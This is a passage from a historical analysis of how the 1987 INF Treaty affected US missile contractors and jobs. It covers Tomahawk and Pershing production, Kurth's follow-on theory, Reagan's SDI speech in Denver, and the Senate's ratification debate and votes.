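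San Diego's cruise missile jobs disappeared in 1992 for reasons other than the INF Treaty. General Dynamics sold its missile operations there to Hughes Aircraft for $450 million. A month later, Hughes announced that it would move most of the 1,200 Tomahawk jobs to Tucson, Arizona, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego to Lose 1,700 Aircraft Jobs*. Another 1,300 Hughes jobs were due to end with the Advanced Cruise Missile, which bombers carried and the treaty did not cover. Convair was also cutting 40% of its remaining 4,200 or so employees because McDonnell Douglas wanted to delay deliveries of airframes for the MD-11 airliner.

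Hickman's account of the Orlando plant's earlier slump shows severe missile layoffs, but no reports of similar layoffs in 1988 have surfaced. That August the company announced Army contracts worth $122 million to make 3,600 Copperheads, laser-guided anti-tank projectiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *Martin Marietta Gets 2 Army Weapons Contracts* reported from Orlando. The contracts kept Copperhead production going into 1990 and were worth about half of the Pershing procurement that the Army expected to avoid over seven and a half years. The lack of reported layoffs is fairly weak evidence, though, because a plant can shrink through retirements and transfers, and a cut of a few dozen jobs might have made only the local paper.

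Subcontractors run out of work on a missile before the prime contractor does, because it needs their parts to finish the missile. Hercules had finished its Pershing motors at Magna before the treaty was signed, so any resulting job cuts would have been caused by the end of the Army's orders rather than the treaty. Salt Lake City newspapers from the summer of 1987 would be the place to look for reports of such cuts. The plant still employed more than 4,000 people at the end of that year, so the motors must have been only part of its work. Goodyear's radar work in Akron presumably also tapered off before final assembly did.

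The jobs that the treaty clearly ended were in the armed forces. According to GAO, when the treaty took effect in June 1988, the Air Force had 8,585 military and 1,099 civilian posts tied to its GLCM units, and the Army had 6,974 military and 43 civilian posts tied to the Pershing. The total, about 16,700, was nearly twice Convair's workforce. Few of the people in these posts are likely to have become unemployed, because the Pentagon told GAO in 1988 that it would use the personnel savings in its early estimates for other needs and would not reduce its headcount.

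General Dynamics did lay off missile workers in the treaty's first year, but at another plant. In November 1988 it announced 600 job cuts at its missile division in Pomona, California, which reduced employment there to 6,389. These cuts exceeded the reported job losses from the treaty's elimination of two missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *General Dynamics to Cut 600 Jobs at Pomona Missile Unit* attributed them to falling Navy orders for Standard anti-aircraft missiles and Phalanx guns. The division had once been the only producer of both, but the Navy had recently opened them to competition. The division won 60% of the Standard orders in 1988, which left it with 370 fewer missiles to build than a year earlier. It kept all the Phalanx work, but the Navy ordered 36 guns instead of 80.

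### The budget cut and the stock market

In late 1987 the contractors faced a much larger threat to their income than the treaty. On 20 November, 18 days before the signing, the White House and Congress agreed on a deficit reduction pact. The pact forced the Pentagon to cut its planned $332.5 billion request for fiscal 1989 by $33 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reduced Defense Budget Entails Risk, Carlucci Says*. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, called the cut in procurement the "biggest hit" in the new budget, and the newspaper reported that it would force the Pentagon to cancel several major weapons.

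Procurement accounted for $22 billion of the $33 billion cut, according to GAO's *Defense Budget and Program Issues Fiscal Year 1989 Budget* (1988). The treaty was expected to save $240 million in the same year, less than 1% of the total cut. *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in February 1988, reported that some planners were concerned that a treaty on long-range missiles might weaken public support for new weapons, but it judged domestic pressure on defence spending to be the greater threat.

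Investors did react to the INF Treaty. Aviation Week (1987) reported in its 14 December issue that the treaty had caused aerospace shares to lag behind a broad rise in the stock market. The shares may still have gained.

The lost missile orders look too small to explain even that. Investors may have been worried about what would come next, since the same summit had cleared the way for talks on halving the two sides' strategic missiles. Strategic missiles involved much more money. For fiscal 1988 Congress provided $864 million for 12 Peacekeepers, long-range missiles that Martin Marietta assembled. That was seven times what it had paid for the last GLCMs.

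The deficit pact is another possible cause, and we cannot separate its effect from the treaty's using a few weeks of share prices. A better test would compare the contractors' shares with the market on the days in July and September 1987 when news of the agreement first broke, before the pact and the October crash.

Martin Marietta had lost the Pershing II and stood to lose more long-range missile work, yet Wall Street analysts widely supported its shares. According to Aviation Week, they cited the company's strong space programmes and recent contract awards.

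## What work did the contractors have instead?

All three missile makers had other contracts to keep plants and staff busy when one product ended. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas went on building nearly the same missile for the Navy. Martin Marietta had no direct successor to the Pershing II, but it had space rockets, long-range missiles and missile-defence research, mostly in Colorado rather than at the Pershing plant in Orlando. Analysts backed the company in December 1987 because of its other contracts.

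### Kurth's follow-on argument

James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, argued from the early 1970s that contractors seldom got such work by chance. He thought the Pentagon tended to give a producer a new contract as the old one ended, a pattern he called the "follow-on imperative". He explained it at a congressional hearing on defence procurement, recorded in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977).

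Kurth counted nine major aerospace production lines in the United States, most of them belonging to companies with at least $1 billion a year in military and space contracts. When one of the nine was about to run out of work, he said, it received a new major contract, usually for a weapon similar in structure to the old one but technically better. For aircraft, the contract normally came about three years before the old production was due to end, roughly the time needed to develop the new model. Missiles took about two years to develop. In the official account of procurement, by contrast, a military service decides that it needs a weapon, several companies bid, and the most cost-effective design wins.

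Senior officers regarded a large production line as a national resource and thought it reckless to let one close, especially as only a few companies could build any given type of aircraft. Managers, shareholders, bankers and workers agreed, so no conspiracy was necessary to keep the lines open. Six of the nine lines were in California, Texas and New York, which had many electoral votes.

By Kurth's count, 15 of the 17 major contracts awarded between 1960 and 1977 fit this pattern. General Dynamics, for example, finished the B-58 bomber in 1962 and began developing the F-111 the same year. When F-111 production ended in 1974, the company began developing the F-16. McDonnell Douglas stopped making the F-4 fighter in 1972 and started producing the F-15 in 1973.

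Kurth said that in at least three cases the officials who judged the bids preferred another company on technical grounds, but their superiors overruled them. This was his answer to the objection that a company that has just built one fighter may be the best choice to build the next. The officials wanted Boeing to build the F-111, but General Dynamics got the contract. Kurth said General Dynamics had lost so much money on an airliner, the Convair 880, that it needed the contract to avoid bankruptcy.

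Jacques Gansler, who had recently left the Pentagon and testified at the same hearing, accepted the pattern but attributed it to how companies bid, whereas Kurth thought the government found work for the factories. Gansler said a company with no other work tends to win the next contract because it puts its best people on the bid and offers a very attractive price, sometimes one it cannot sustain. He conceded that inertia also plays some part, since a service that has tanks will study another tank.

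One of Kurth's forecasts came true. He told the committee that Boeing, whose Minuteman III missile line was closing, would probably get either the MX missile or a cruise missile, and in 1980 the Pentagon chose Boeing to build the Air Force's air-launched cruise missile. This does not settle the argument, because Boeing won a competitive fly-off against General Dynamics, which is what Gansler would have expected of a company that needed the work. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) wrote that his explanation was limited and did not easily account for the decision to put several warheads on each long-range missile. He concluded that no single theory was enough.

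Kurth was trying to explain why the United States bought so many weapons, so applying his idea to arms control is an inference. Companies had less reason to fight for an old weapon if they could expect new work whenever production of one ended. His list of production lines included General Dynamics and two divisions of McDonnell Douglas but not Martin Marietta, so Martin Marietta provides a new test of the idea.

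### The Navy's Tomahawk

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas did not need a new missile to replace the GLCM, because they were already building a very similar one for the Navy, the Tomahawk. In January 1977 the Pentagon put the Air Force's and the Navy's cruise missiles under one project office. Its director had orders to make the versions as alike as possible, according to *The Joint Cruise Missiles Project* (Conrow, Smith and Barbour, 1982), a history that the office paid the research organisation RAND to write. The GLCM and the Tomahawk shared an engine and guidance for attacking targets on land. The large differences were in the equipment around the missile, as the GLCM needed trucks, launchers and mobile control centres instead of ships and submarines.

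General Dynamics had originally supplied the airframes and McDonnell Douglas the guidance, but the project office required them to license their designs to each other and exchange technology. Each could then produce a complete missile, apart from the engine and some other parts that the government supplied. The office wanted price competition and a safeguard against interrupted production. The arrangement also let workers who had finished an Air Force missile move to a Navy one with little retraining. From 1984 the two companies shared the Navy's order each year.

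The table uses the Congressional Budget Office's *Total Quantities and Unit Procurement Cost Tables 1974-1995*. The last two columns add the GLCM, whose final order came in fiscal 1987.

| Fiscal year | Navy Tomahawks ordered | Cost ($ million) | Both versions ordered | Cost of both ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 124 | 318 | 244 | 897 |
| 1985 | 180 | 541 | 300 | 1,110 |
| 1986 | 249 | 625 | 344 | 1,099 |
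| 1987 | 324 | 681 | 400 | 801 |
| 1988 | 475 | 831 | 475 | 831 |
| 1989 | 510 | 671 | 510 | 671 |
| 1990 | 400 | 651 | 400 | 651 |
| 1991 | 678 | 1,046 | 678 | 1,046 |
| 1992 | 176 | 411 | 176 | 411 |

The end of the GLCM did not reduce the total number of missiles ordered, which rose every year from 1984 to 1989. In fiscal 1988 alone, the Navy increased its order by 151 missiles, about twice the number in the last GLCM order.

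The companies were building more missiles for less money, and the treaty had little to do with it. Funding for both versions together fell by a quarter between fiscal 1986 and fiscal 1988, and fell further in 1989. Part of the decline came from the end of spending on GLCM launchers and other ground equipment, which Navy orders could not replace. The Navy was also paying less for each missile, about $1.3 million in fiscal 1989 compared with $2.5 million in fiscal 1986, probably because of larger orders and competition between the two producers.

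The Navy took over $114 million of leftover GLCM parts, equal to about 14% of its Tomahawk budget for fiscal 1988. The Air Force kept most of the other reusable equipment. According to GAO, the Air Force planned to reconfigure 76 launch control centres worth about $6 million each, which made up most of the more than $550 million of equipment it had found a use for. This reuse saved the government money but gave the manufacturers little new work beyond the alterations.

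The timing of the extra Navy orders looks a little suspicious, as if they were compensation for the treaty. Navy orders had been rising by 56 to 75 missiles a year, then rose by 151 in fiscal 1988. The additional increase is close to the 76 GLCMs that the Air Force had bought the year before and did not buy again, and Congress settled the fiscal 1988 budget only after the treaty was signed.

But the 1988 increase was 47%, almost the same as the 45% increase in 1985, when no treaty was in sight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southland Jobs on the Line in Bush Defense Plan*, Pentagon officials had said that the Navy intended to buy 4,000 Tomahawks, and by the end of fiscal 1987 Congress had funded only 1,045. The 1988 orders look like part of a plan that was already under way. The Pentagon's original fiscal 1988 request, sent to Congress in January 1987, would be a good test of this,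 since the Soviet Union had not yet agreed to a separate INF treaty. If the request was already for about 475 missiles, the treaty cannot explain the increase.

### Martin Marietta's other programmes

Martin Marietta had a much wider range of work. It had more than 68,000 employees, 14,735 of them in Colorado, according to the Reagan Library file prepared for the president's visit to Denver. The table lists its main military and space programmes there.

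| Programme | Martin Marietta's part | Position in late 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Titan IV rocket | Building and launching it for the Air Force | Ten ordered in 1985, since raised to 23 |
| Titan II rocket | Converting retired nuclear missiles into satellite launchers | 13 on order, with launches planned from 1988 to 1995 |
| Commercial Titan | Selling satellite launches to other customers | Subsidiary set up in May 1987 |
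| Peacekeeper (MX) | Assembly, testing and support | In production |
| Small ICBM ("Midgetman") | Assembly, testing and support, and the section that carries the warhead | In development, with flight tests due in 1989 |
| Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) | Design studies, tracking experiments, work on a space-based interceptor | Research contracts |
| NASA spacecraft | Building the Magellan probe to Venus, preliminary design of space station modules | Magellan due for launch in 1989 |

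SDI was Reagan's research programme on defence against ballistic missiles, which he had announced in March 1983. Critics and newspapers called it "Star Wars".

Most of these programmes began before the treaty and for other reasons. The Air Force chose Martin Marietta to build the Titan IV in February 1985, more than two years before the Soviet Union accepted the zero option. It later increased its order from 10 rockets to 23, probably largely because the military moved satellites from the shuttle to rockets after the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986. Martin Marietta was a large contractor with several government customers, and this work was not compensation for the end of the Pershing II.

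But Kurth's argument was about production lines, and Martin Marietta fits it less well. A Titan contract in Denver could employ Pershing engineers from Orlando only if they moved. Orlando had other Army work, including the Copperhead projectile. It also built much of the Patriot air-defence missile as a subcontractor to Raytheon. Congress funded 440 Patriots in fiscal 1985, the year of the last Pershing order, and 700 in fiscal 1987. That growth may have absorbed some of the Pershing workforce. The Patriot work was not a follow-on contract in Kurth's sense, because the Patriot was a different kind of missile and had been in production alongside the Pershing for years.

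Martin Marietta also stood to gain work from ADATS, an air-defence missile that the Army chose in late 1987 and that the company was to supply with the Swiss firm Oerlikon. Congress paid $119 million for 60 of them in fiscal 1989 and funded no more after that. Martin Marietta's experience in Orlando suggests that a company could usually find new Army work, but that winning a contract did not guarantee continued production.

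### Reagan in Denver, 24 November 1987

Two weeks before the summit, Reagan flew to Colorado to visit Martin Marietta's plant at Waterton, outside Denver. At the airport, he announced that Shultz and the Soviet negotiators in Geneva appeared to have resolved all the remaining issues, including verification (Reagan 1987, *Remarks on Arms Control and an Informal Exchange With Reporters*). A reporter asked whether he would delay SDI to get a further deal on long-range missiles. Reagan declined to discuss it, but said that SDI was "not a bargaining chip".

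He then went to the plant for a classified briefing on SDI, including Zenith Star, a laser programme for which Martin Marietta was the contractor. Afterwards he told the employees, "You're not working to build a bargaining chip," and promised that nobody would trade their work away (American Presidency Project, *Remarks on the Strategic Defense Initiative to Martin Marietta Denver Astronautics Employees*). He said that no agreement was worth giving up SDI.

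In the same speech he said he hoped to sign a treaty that would eliminate a whole class of missiles, and he credited the deployment of "the cruise and Pershings in Europe". He did not mention that his hosts had built the Pershings. Nearly two hours earlier he had told reporters that the treaty was all but finished, so he was probably keeping to his prepared text when he spoke of hoping to sign one. The Reagan Library has a draft of the speech dated 21 November, three days before the call from Geneva, with both SDI and INF in its heading.

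The president took away one Martin Marietta missile and guaranteed another Martin Marietta programme on the same day, but the planning papers do not support the idea that this was a bargain. The memo for the visit, *Presidential Address on SDI* (1987), by Colin Powell, then national security adviser, gives the purpose as visiting an SDI facility and speaking about the programme, and also about arms reductions. It does not mention the Pershing or anything else the company might be losing. The 2,000 employees in the audience worked in Denver, and the Pershing staff were in Florida.

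Reagan's remark about a bargaining chip was meant to tell Moscow, and members of Congress who wanted to cut SDI, that he would not accept curbs on it. The Soviet Union wanted those curbs in return for deep cuts in long-range missiles, and Reagan had refused, as the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Defends SDI, Says It Will Change History* explained on the day of the speech. At the summit two weeks later, according to Aviation Week, the Soviet side backed away from linking the two issues.

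Even so, the speech was good news for the company. Reagan argued that a defence against missiles would make arms treaties safer, because the other side would gain less by cheating and hiding a few missiles. On that reasoning, each new treaty would strengthen the case for SDI, and a company with SDI contracts could profit from disarmament. But Martin Marietta's SDI work was mostly studies and experiments, Congress controlled the money, and Reagan had only 14 months left in office.

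### The missiles nobody could now build

The treaty did end one programme that closely fits Kurth's description of a follow-on, a similar missile from the same producer that would have been ready as Pershing II production ended. This was the Pershing IB, essentially a Pershing II with one of its two rocket stages removed, which gave it about the same 740-kilometre range as the old Pershing IA. The Army had seen it as the Pershing IA's replacement, and the obvious customer was West Germany, which had 72 Pershing IAs. Once the treaty covered the shorter-range missiles, Martin Marietta could not build it for anyone.

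Congress paid an average of $5.6 million for each Pershing II, so the lost sale of 72 missiles would have been worth about $400 million. That is probably too high for a missile with one stage, although it leaves out any American orders. Spread over three years, $400 million would have been less than 3% of Martin Marietta's annual sales. The company might have made even less, because American negotiators had for a time wanted the right to convert existing Pershing IIs into Pershing IBs, and conversions would have needed far less factory work than new missiles.

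The value of a conventional ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) is harder to estimate. Developing one would have taken little technical work, because the Navy already had a conventional Tomahawk for attacking targets on land, and analysts expected more spending on advanced conventional weapons. But the Pentagon had ordered no conventional GLCMs, and companies could still sell conventional cruise missiles for ships, submarines and aircraft. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas lost one way of selling the Tomahawk while the Navy was buying up to 500 a year.

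### Fears for the new work

In December 1987 the contractors had more reason to worry about their replacement work than about the missiles they were losing. The Los Angeles Times' *Possible Budget Cuts Peril Defense Jobs in Orange County* reported that the Air Force had recommended cancelling the Midgetman missile. The Pentagon estimated that 500 warheads would cost $45 billion on Midgetmen and $12 billion on Peacekeepers carried by train. Congressional negotiators kept the Midgetman program going with $700 million for the year, but Senator Pete Wilson of California, who opposed the missile, doubted that the Air Force would ever build it.

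Martin Marietta was partly protected because it had the same assembly and testing role on both missiles, so it would have some work whichever one the Pentagon chose, though the cheaper choice meant a smaller programme. Rockwell had more at stake, with 900 people working on the Midgetman in Anaheim and a new $484 million contract.

McDonnell Douglas had its own setback that December. It had just won a $1.9 billion contract for part of NASA's space station and planned to hire 1,000 to 1,300 people in Huntington Beach, California, when congressional negotiators gave the station $425 million for the year instead of the $767 million NASA had requested. The company said it was "disappointed" but thought there was enough to get started. The $342 million shortfall was larger than the $219 million the Pentagon expected to save in the same year by ending both INF missiles, so the company could better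 protect its income by lobbying for the station than by lobbying against the treaty.

### The cuts of 1991 and 1992

The replacement work lasted about four years. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced sharp reductions in nuclear weapons. He ended development of the rail-based Peacekeeper, which the Senate had rejected the day before, and singled out the nuclear version of the Tomahawk for cuts. He spared the Midgetman, then cancelled it the following January. Congress had bought 12 Peacekeepers a year from fiscal 1986 to fiscal 1991 and none after that. Of the weapons programmes that had softened the treaty's effect on Martin Marietta in 1987, SDI fared best in the September announcement.

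Tomahawk orders fell at the same time, from 678 in fiscal 1991 to 176 in fiscal 1992. The drop was more than six times the size of the last GLCM order. Bush's announcement may explain part of it, but the 1991 figure was also unusually high. The Navy first fired Tomahawks in combat that year, in the Gulf War, and had to replace them. The General Dynamics spokeswoman would not say what proportion of the missiles were nuclear.

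General Dynamics sold its missile business to Hughes in May 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Bracing for an Economic Nose-Dive* reported that the Convair missile operations employed 4,500 people and that General Dynamics also wanted to sell the division's aircraft fuselage and electronics businesses, which could affect another 6,000. Convair had bought $57 million of goods and services from 600 local suppliers the year before, most of them small. One supplier, a distributor of metal-cutting tools, made about 30% of its sales to Convair.

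Kurth's argument would not lead one to expect the move to Tucson that came next, since the Pentagon made no effort on the scale he described to keep an established production line going. But in 1977 he had told Congress that the country needed only seven or eight of its major production lines, and had recommended the alternative of letting the weakest shrink gradually through attrition.

The missile itself survived. Congress funded another 200 Tomahawks in fiscal 1993 and 216 in fiscal 1994, but General Dynamics no longer built them.

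## Who opposed the treaty, and why did they lose?

The contractors left the fight against the treaty to a handful of conservative senators, several officials from earlier Republican administrations and the general who had just stepped down as NATO's commander. These opponents argued about the defence of Western Europe and Soviet honesty, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988.

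### The case against the treaty

The most serious objection concerned conventional forces. The Soviet Union and its allies had far more of them in Europe than NATO did, so NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons if it began to lose a war. American missiles in Europe made that threat more credible. Critics said that removing them would "decouple" the defence of the United States from that of Western Europe, a worry that Time's *An Interview with Richard Nixon* summarised in 1987.

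In a joint newspaper article that April, Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his former national security adviser and secretary of state, wrote that signing the agreement then under negotiation would be "a profound mistake" unless Moscow accepted major changes. They wanted to link it to ending the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Administration officials thought this demand would make a treaty impossible, and they had some reason to think so. When a senator made a similar proposal in 1988, Shultz reminded him that 23 nations had been discussing conventional forces for 14 years without settling anything, according to Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*.

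Kissinger also lobbied Reagan that spring. The historian Ronald Granieri, in a collection edited by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, writes that Kissinger doubted whether inspections could guarantee Soviet compliance. *INF Arms Control*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, argued that Moscow was using arms control to break up NATO.

General Bernard Rogers, who had commanded NATO's forces for eight years, had criticised Reagan's proposal at Reykjavik to remove the missiles. In February 1987 NATO announced that Reagan had told him to step down at the end of June. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) called the decision expected, so his criticism may not have caused it. Rogers said the treaty put Western Europe on the "slippery slope of denuclearization" and would make the continent safe for conventional war.

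Rogers also argued that although NATO could replace the banned missiles with aircraft and air-launched cruise missiles, cruise missiles were too slow to hit urgent targets such as mobile Soviet missiles, and Soviet air defences might shoot them down, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Maintaining credible deterrence in Europe*. By November 1987 he had conceded defeat and was urging governments to modernise the 4,600 nuclear weapons they would still have in Europe, Stars and Stripes (1987) reported. Had they followed his advice, the treaty would have led to new orders for weapons makers.

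Another objection was that the treaty would ban the conventional version of the GLCM. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces’ Balance* argued that NATO needed thousands of these missiles to hit Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. Bombers would face strong air defences and could be destroyed on their airfields, whereas truck-borne launchers could move and hide. Submarines could also carry cruise missiles, but not in those numbers at an affordable price. This was the military argument closest to the contractors' commercial interest, since General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas would probably have built the missiles, but the article discussed only the defence of Europe.

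Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, focused on Soviet cheating. He gave Shultz a classified document that he said showed the Soviet Union had misled the United States about the number of its missiles. The CIA's and the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimates of the SS-20 force did differ by roughly 300 missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty*. Caspar Weinberger, who had recently retired as defence secretary, said he did not know which figure was right and that nobody had claimed verification would be perfect. Helms also complained that the treaty did not require the warheads to be destroyed, an argument that Time said made him sound like a liberal.

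The administration's military witnesses rejected the main objection. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the treaty was "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable". General John Galvin, who succeeded Rogers at NATO, said he could still deter an attack and defend Europe. Both men served under Reagan and might have found it hard to say otherwise, though Rogers had criticised the president's policy while still in command.

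Many of the critics still wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. Brent Scowcroft, another former national security adviser, said in November 1987 that rejecting it would cause "a complete traumatization of our allies" and that Nixon and Kissinger also favoured ratification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratification of Arms Treaty Called Vital* (1987). European governments had accepted the missiles despite large protests, and then accepted their removal. If the Senate blocked the deal, they would have reason to doubt that Washington could keep any agreement. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, thought the treaty left Europe somewhat more vulnerable but endorsed it for the same reason.

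Even Rogers wavered in his opposition. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Defense Chief Brown Supports INF Treaty* reported an early 1988 speech in which Rogers urged the Senate to reject the treaty. At about the same time, he said that the treaty was wrong but that failure to approve it could be disastrous for NATO.

### Did anyone argue from jobs?

None of the opponents' reported arguments concerned jobs or factories. Helms came closest when he asked the GAO for the cost of the two missile programmes and the treaty's likely costs and savings. The answers could have helped him argue that the country was wasting expensive new weapons, or that the savings were small, but they included nothing about employment in the plants. The amendments he offered two months later were about Soviet conduct and the treaty's legal standing.

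Senators may have raised the loss of factory jobs during the ratification debate, and the Congressional Record for May 1988 would show whether anyone did. But they had little to gain from this argument, because few jobs were at stake and keeping nuclear missiles in Europe to protect them would have sounded terrible.

### How the treaty gained support

Reagan had proposed the deal himself. In October 1981 Weinberger suggested a "bold plan, sweeping in nature, to capture world opinion", and recommended zero missiles on both sides. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, objected that the Soviet Union would never negotiate on that basis, but Reagan sided with Weinberger.

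Many people thought the zero option was a publicity stunt, because it asked Moscow to scrap missiles already in place in return for the cancellation of American missiles that had not yet arrived. Lawrence Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, sees the offer as an adjustment to the antinuclear mood of the time. Granieri and Beth Fischer, another contributor to the volume by Gassert and colleagues, argue that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Whatever his motive, by 1987 the United States had been publicly asking for zero for more than five years, and refusing it would have been embarrassing. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *Arms-Control Obstacles That Needn’t Be*, observed that Reagan only had to accept "yes" as an answer to his own proposal.

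Gorbachev opened the way to a deal in February 1987, when he stopped tying these missiles to limits on SDI, which Reagan had refused to trade away. Fischer explains that Soviet military scientists had concluded that SDI was unlikely to work any time soon, and that cheap countermeasures could overwhelm it if it did. The link had also blocked the arms cuts Gorbachev wanted.

Gorbachev also gave up the newly deployed SS-23 missile. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), based on declassified documents, says he hoped to sign a second treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office, so he had reason to make large concessions to get the first.

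Reagan also needed a success, because his presidency had been in trouble since late 1986 over the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. In December 1986 he noted in his diary that 60% of people did not think he was telling the truth. In August 1987 the Reuters correspondent Carol Giacomo pointed out in *Arms pact the salve of Reagan term?* that Reagan, an ageing anti-Communist, might now owe his political rescue to a Soviet leader.

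The terms were also hard to attack as a bad bargain, because the Soviet Union was giving up about twice as many missiles as the United States. Graham Allison (1987), in *Why Say NO to 1,500 Warheads?*, thought advocates were overselling the deal but that removing more than 1,500 Soviet warheads was clearly worth doing. Shultz replied in Time's *A Reply to Nixon and Kissinger* that "we should collect our winnings". Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, told senators that the principle of unequal cuts might later apply to long-range weapons, of which the Soviet Union had many more. Opponents therefore had to argue that the American missiles were worth more than their numbers suggested, which was a harder case to make to the public.

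Conservatives were divided over the treaty. In May 1987 *National Review*, the magazine that had done much to build Reagan's movement, put "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover. Its founder, William F. Buckley, sent the president an advance copy with assurances of friendship. Haig, Jack Kemp and Pat Robertson, all seeking the Republican presidential nomination, opposed the agreement when Reagan announced it in September, and Bob Dole, the party's leader in the Senate, was sceptical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Vows to Press for Cut in Long-Range Arms*. But Reagan had presided over the largest peacetime military build-up in American history, and few voters would believe he was soft on Moscow. Weinberger, the cabinet's best-known hard-liner, endorsed the treaty and said he had first proposed it. A Democratic president who signed the same treaty would probably have lost the support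 of many more Republicans.

The Democrats wanted the treaty and had won control of the Senate in the 1986 elections. If the Republicans had kept their majority, Helms might have chaired the committee that handled the treaty. Instead the Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, set the timetable, and Democrats did most of the work of bringing the treaty to a vote before Reagan's summit in Moscow.

Polls gave wavering Republicans a reason to support the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* found after the Washington summit that Republicans, by 8 to 1, were more likely, not less, to vote for a presidential candidate who supported it. Among Democrats the ratio was 15 to 1. Nearly a quarter of Republicans and independents said that if conservative Republican senators blocked the treaty, that alone would make them vote for the Democrat in 1988. People often overstate how much one issue would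 sway them, and the summit was fresh in their minds, but the result would still have been unwelcome to a Republican senator facing an election. The following May, an ABC-Washington Post poll reported in NZPA-Reuter's *Backing for Reagan* found that 70% approved of Reagan's handling of Soviet relations.

The opposition shrank as the vote approached. Opponents needed 34 votes to block the treaty if every senator voted. Scowcroft guessed in November 1987 that 20 to 25 senators were against it. *Time* counted no more than a dozen when the hearings opened, and supporters expected about ten votes against it in the end. In April the House of Representatives, which has no formal role in treaties, endorsed the INF Treaty by 393 to 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

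### The Senate debate

The opponents' best hope was to amend the treaty. Approval needed two-thirds of the Senate, but a simple majority could change the text, and any change would have sent the negotiators back to Geneva. The table lists the main attempts, with figures from newspaper reports and from Voteview, a database of congressional votes whose record of the final vote is *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586* (1988). Most of the votes listed were on motions to "table" a proposal, which kills it without a direct vote, so "for" here means voting to keep the proposal alive.

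| Date (May 1988) | Sponsor | Proposal | For | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Helms | Declare the treaty invalid because no Soviet government official had signed it | 6 | 91 | Voteview |
| 20 | Symms | Wait until the president certified Soviet compliance with the 1972 treaty on missile defence | 11 | 85 | Voteview |
| 20 | Humphrey | Wait until NATO had supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | 8 | 73 | Voteview |
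| 23 | Helms | Wait until the president certified the Soviet count of SS-20s | 13 | 81 | Voteview |
| 23 | Wallop | Ban any other missile stage that resembled a banned one | 26 | 68 | Voteview |
| 23 | Humphrey | Wait for a treaty on long-range weapons | 5 | 81 | Voteview |
| 25 | Helms | Allow either side to end the treaty if the other gave false data | 10 | 89 | Los Angeles Times |
| 25 | Hollings | Exempt conventional GLCMs | 28 | 69 | Los Angeles Times |

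Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming had identified a real weakness in the treaty, the similarity between the first stages of the banned SS-20 and the legal SS-25. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, drew the most support of anyone in the table. He argued that giving up conventional GLCMs would widen the Warsaw Pact's lead in conventional forces. The United States had agreed to include them in the ban because inspectors could not easily tell them from nuclear ones and because Soviet negotiators objected strongly to an exemption.

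The hearings uncovered flaws that the administration had missed. Shultz had to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Geneva to settle questions from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, which delayed the final debate by several days.

The closest votes concerned another treaty, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted the testing of missile defences. Reagan's officials had claimed that its secret negotiating record allowed a broader reading, under which they could test SDI weapons. Democrats wanted to hold the president to a treaty's meaning as the Senate understood it when approving the text, and the INF Treaty gave them a chance to establish that rule.

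Joseph Biden of Delaware had Shultz set out the history of the INF negotiations in detail. Sam Nunn of Georgia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, invited Moscow to say so if it disagreed with the administration's account, and said he would treat silence as assent. The administration gave the Senate access to the negotiating record, which filled 31 bound volumes, according to the Reagan Library (1988).

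Biden's idea became a condition of the Senate's approval. Byrd's version required the president to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" he shared with the Senate at the time of the vote, and barred him from adopting a different interpretation without the Senate's approval. Twenty Republicans supported the condition. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, thought it violated the Constitution and international law, and offered two amendments to soften it. The amendments lost 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. Reagan objected to the condition on the day of the vote and again in a message to the Senate on 10 June.

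If any vote in the debate mattered commercially to Martin Marietta, it was probably one of these, because the company had SDI contracts. No sign has surfaced that it lobbied on them either.

The approaching Moscow summit brought the Senate debate to an end. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes fears that election-year politics would delay the vote until 1989. Reagan left for Moscow while the Senate was still debating, and on 25 May Helms told reporters, "I am licked." The Senate voted two days later, and the White House rushed the documents to Moscow.

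### The roll call and the factories

The final vote is a rough test of whether the missile plants influenced senators. The plants that did the main work on the two missiles were in five states, and none of those states' ten senators voted against the treaty.

| State | Main work on the missiles | Senators in May 1988 | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | GLCMs and their launchers, San Diego | Alan Cranston (D), Pete Wilson (R) | 0 |
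| Florida | Pershing II, Orlando; GLCMs, Titusville | Lawton Chiles (D), Bob Graham (D) | 0 |
| Maryland | Pershing launchers, Middle River | Paul Sarbanes (D), Barbara Mikulski (D) | 0 |
| Ohio | Pershing guidance, Akron | John Glenn (D), Howard Metzenbaum (D) | 0 |
| Utah | Pershing rocket motors, Magna | Jake Garn (R), Orrin Hatch (R) | 0 |

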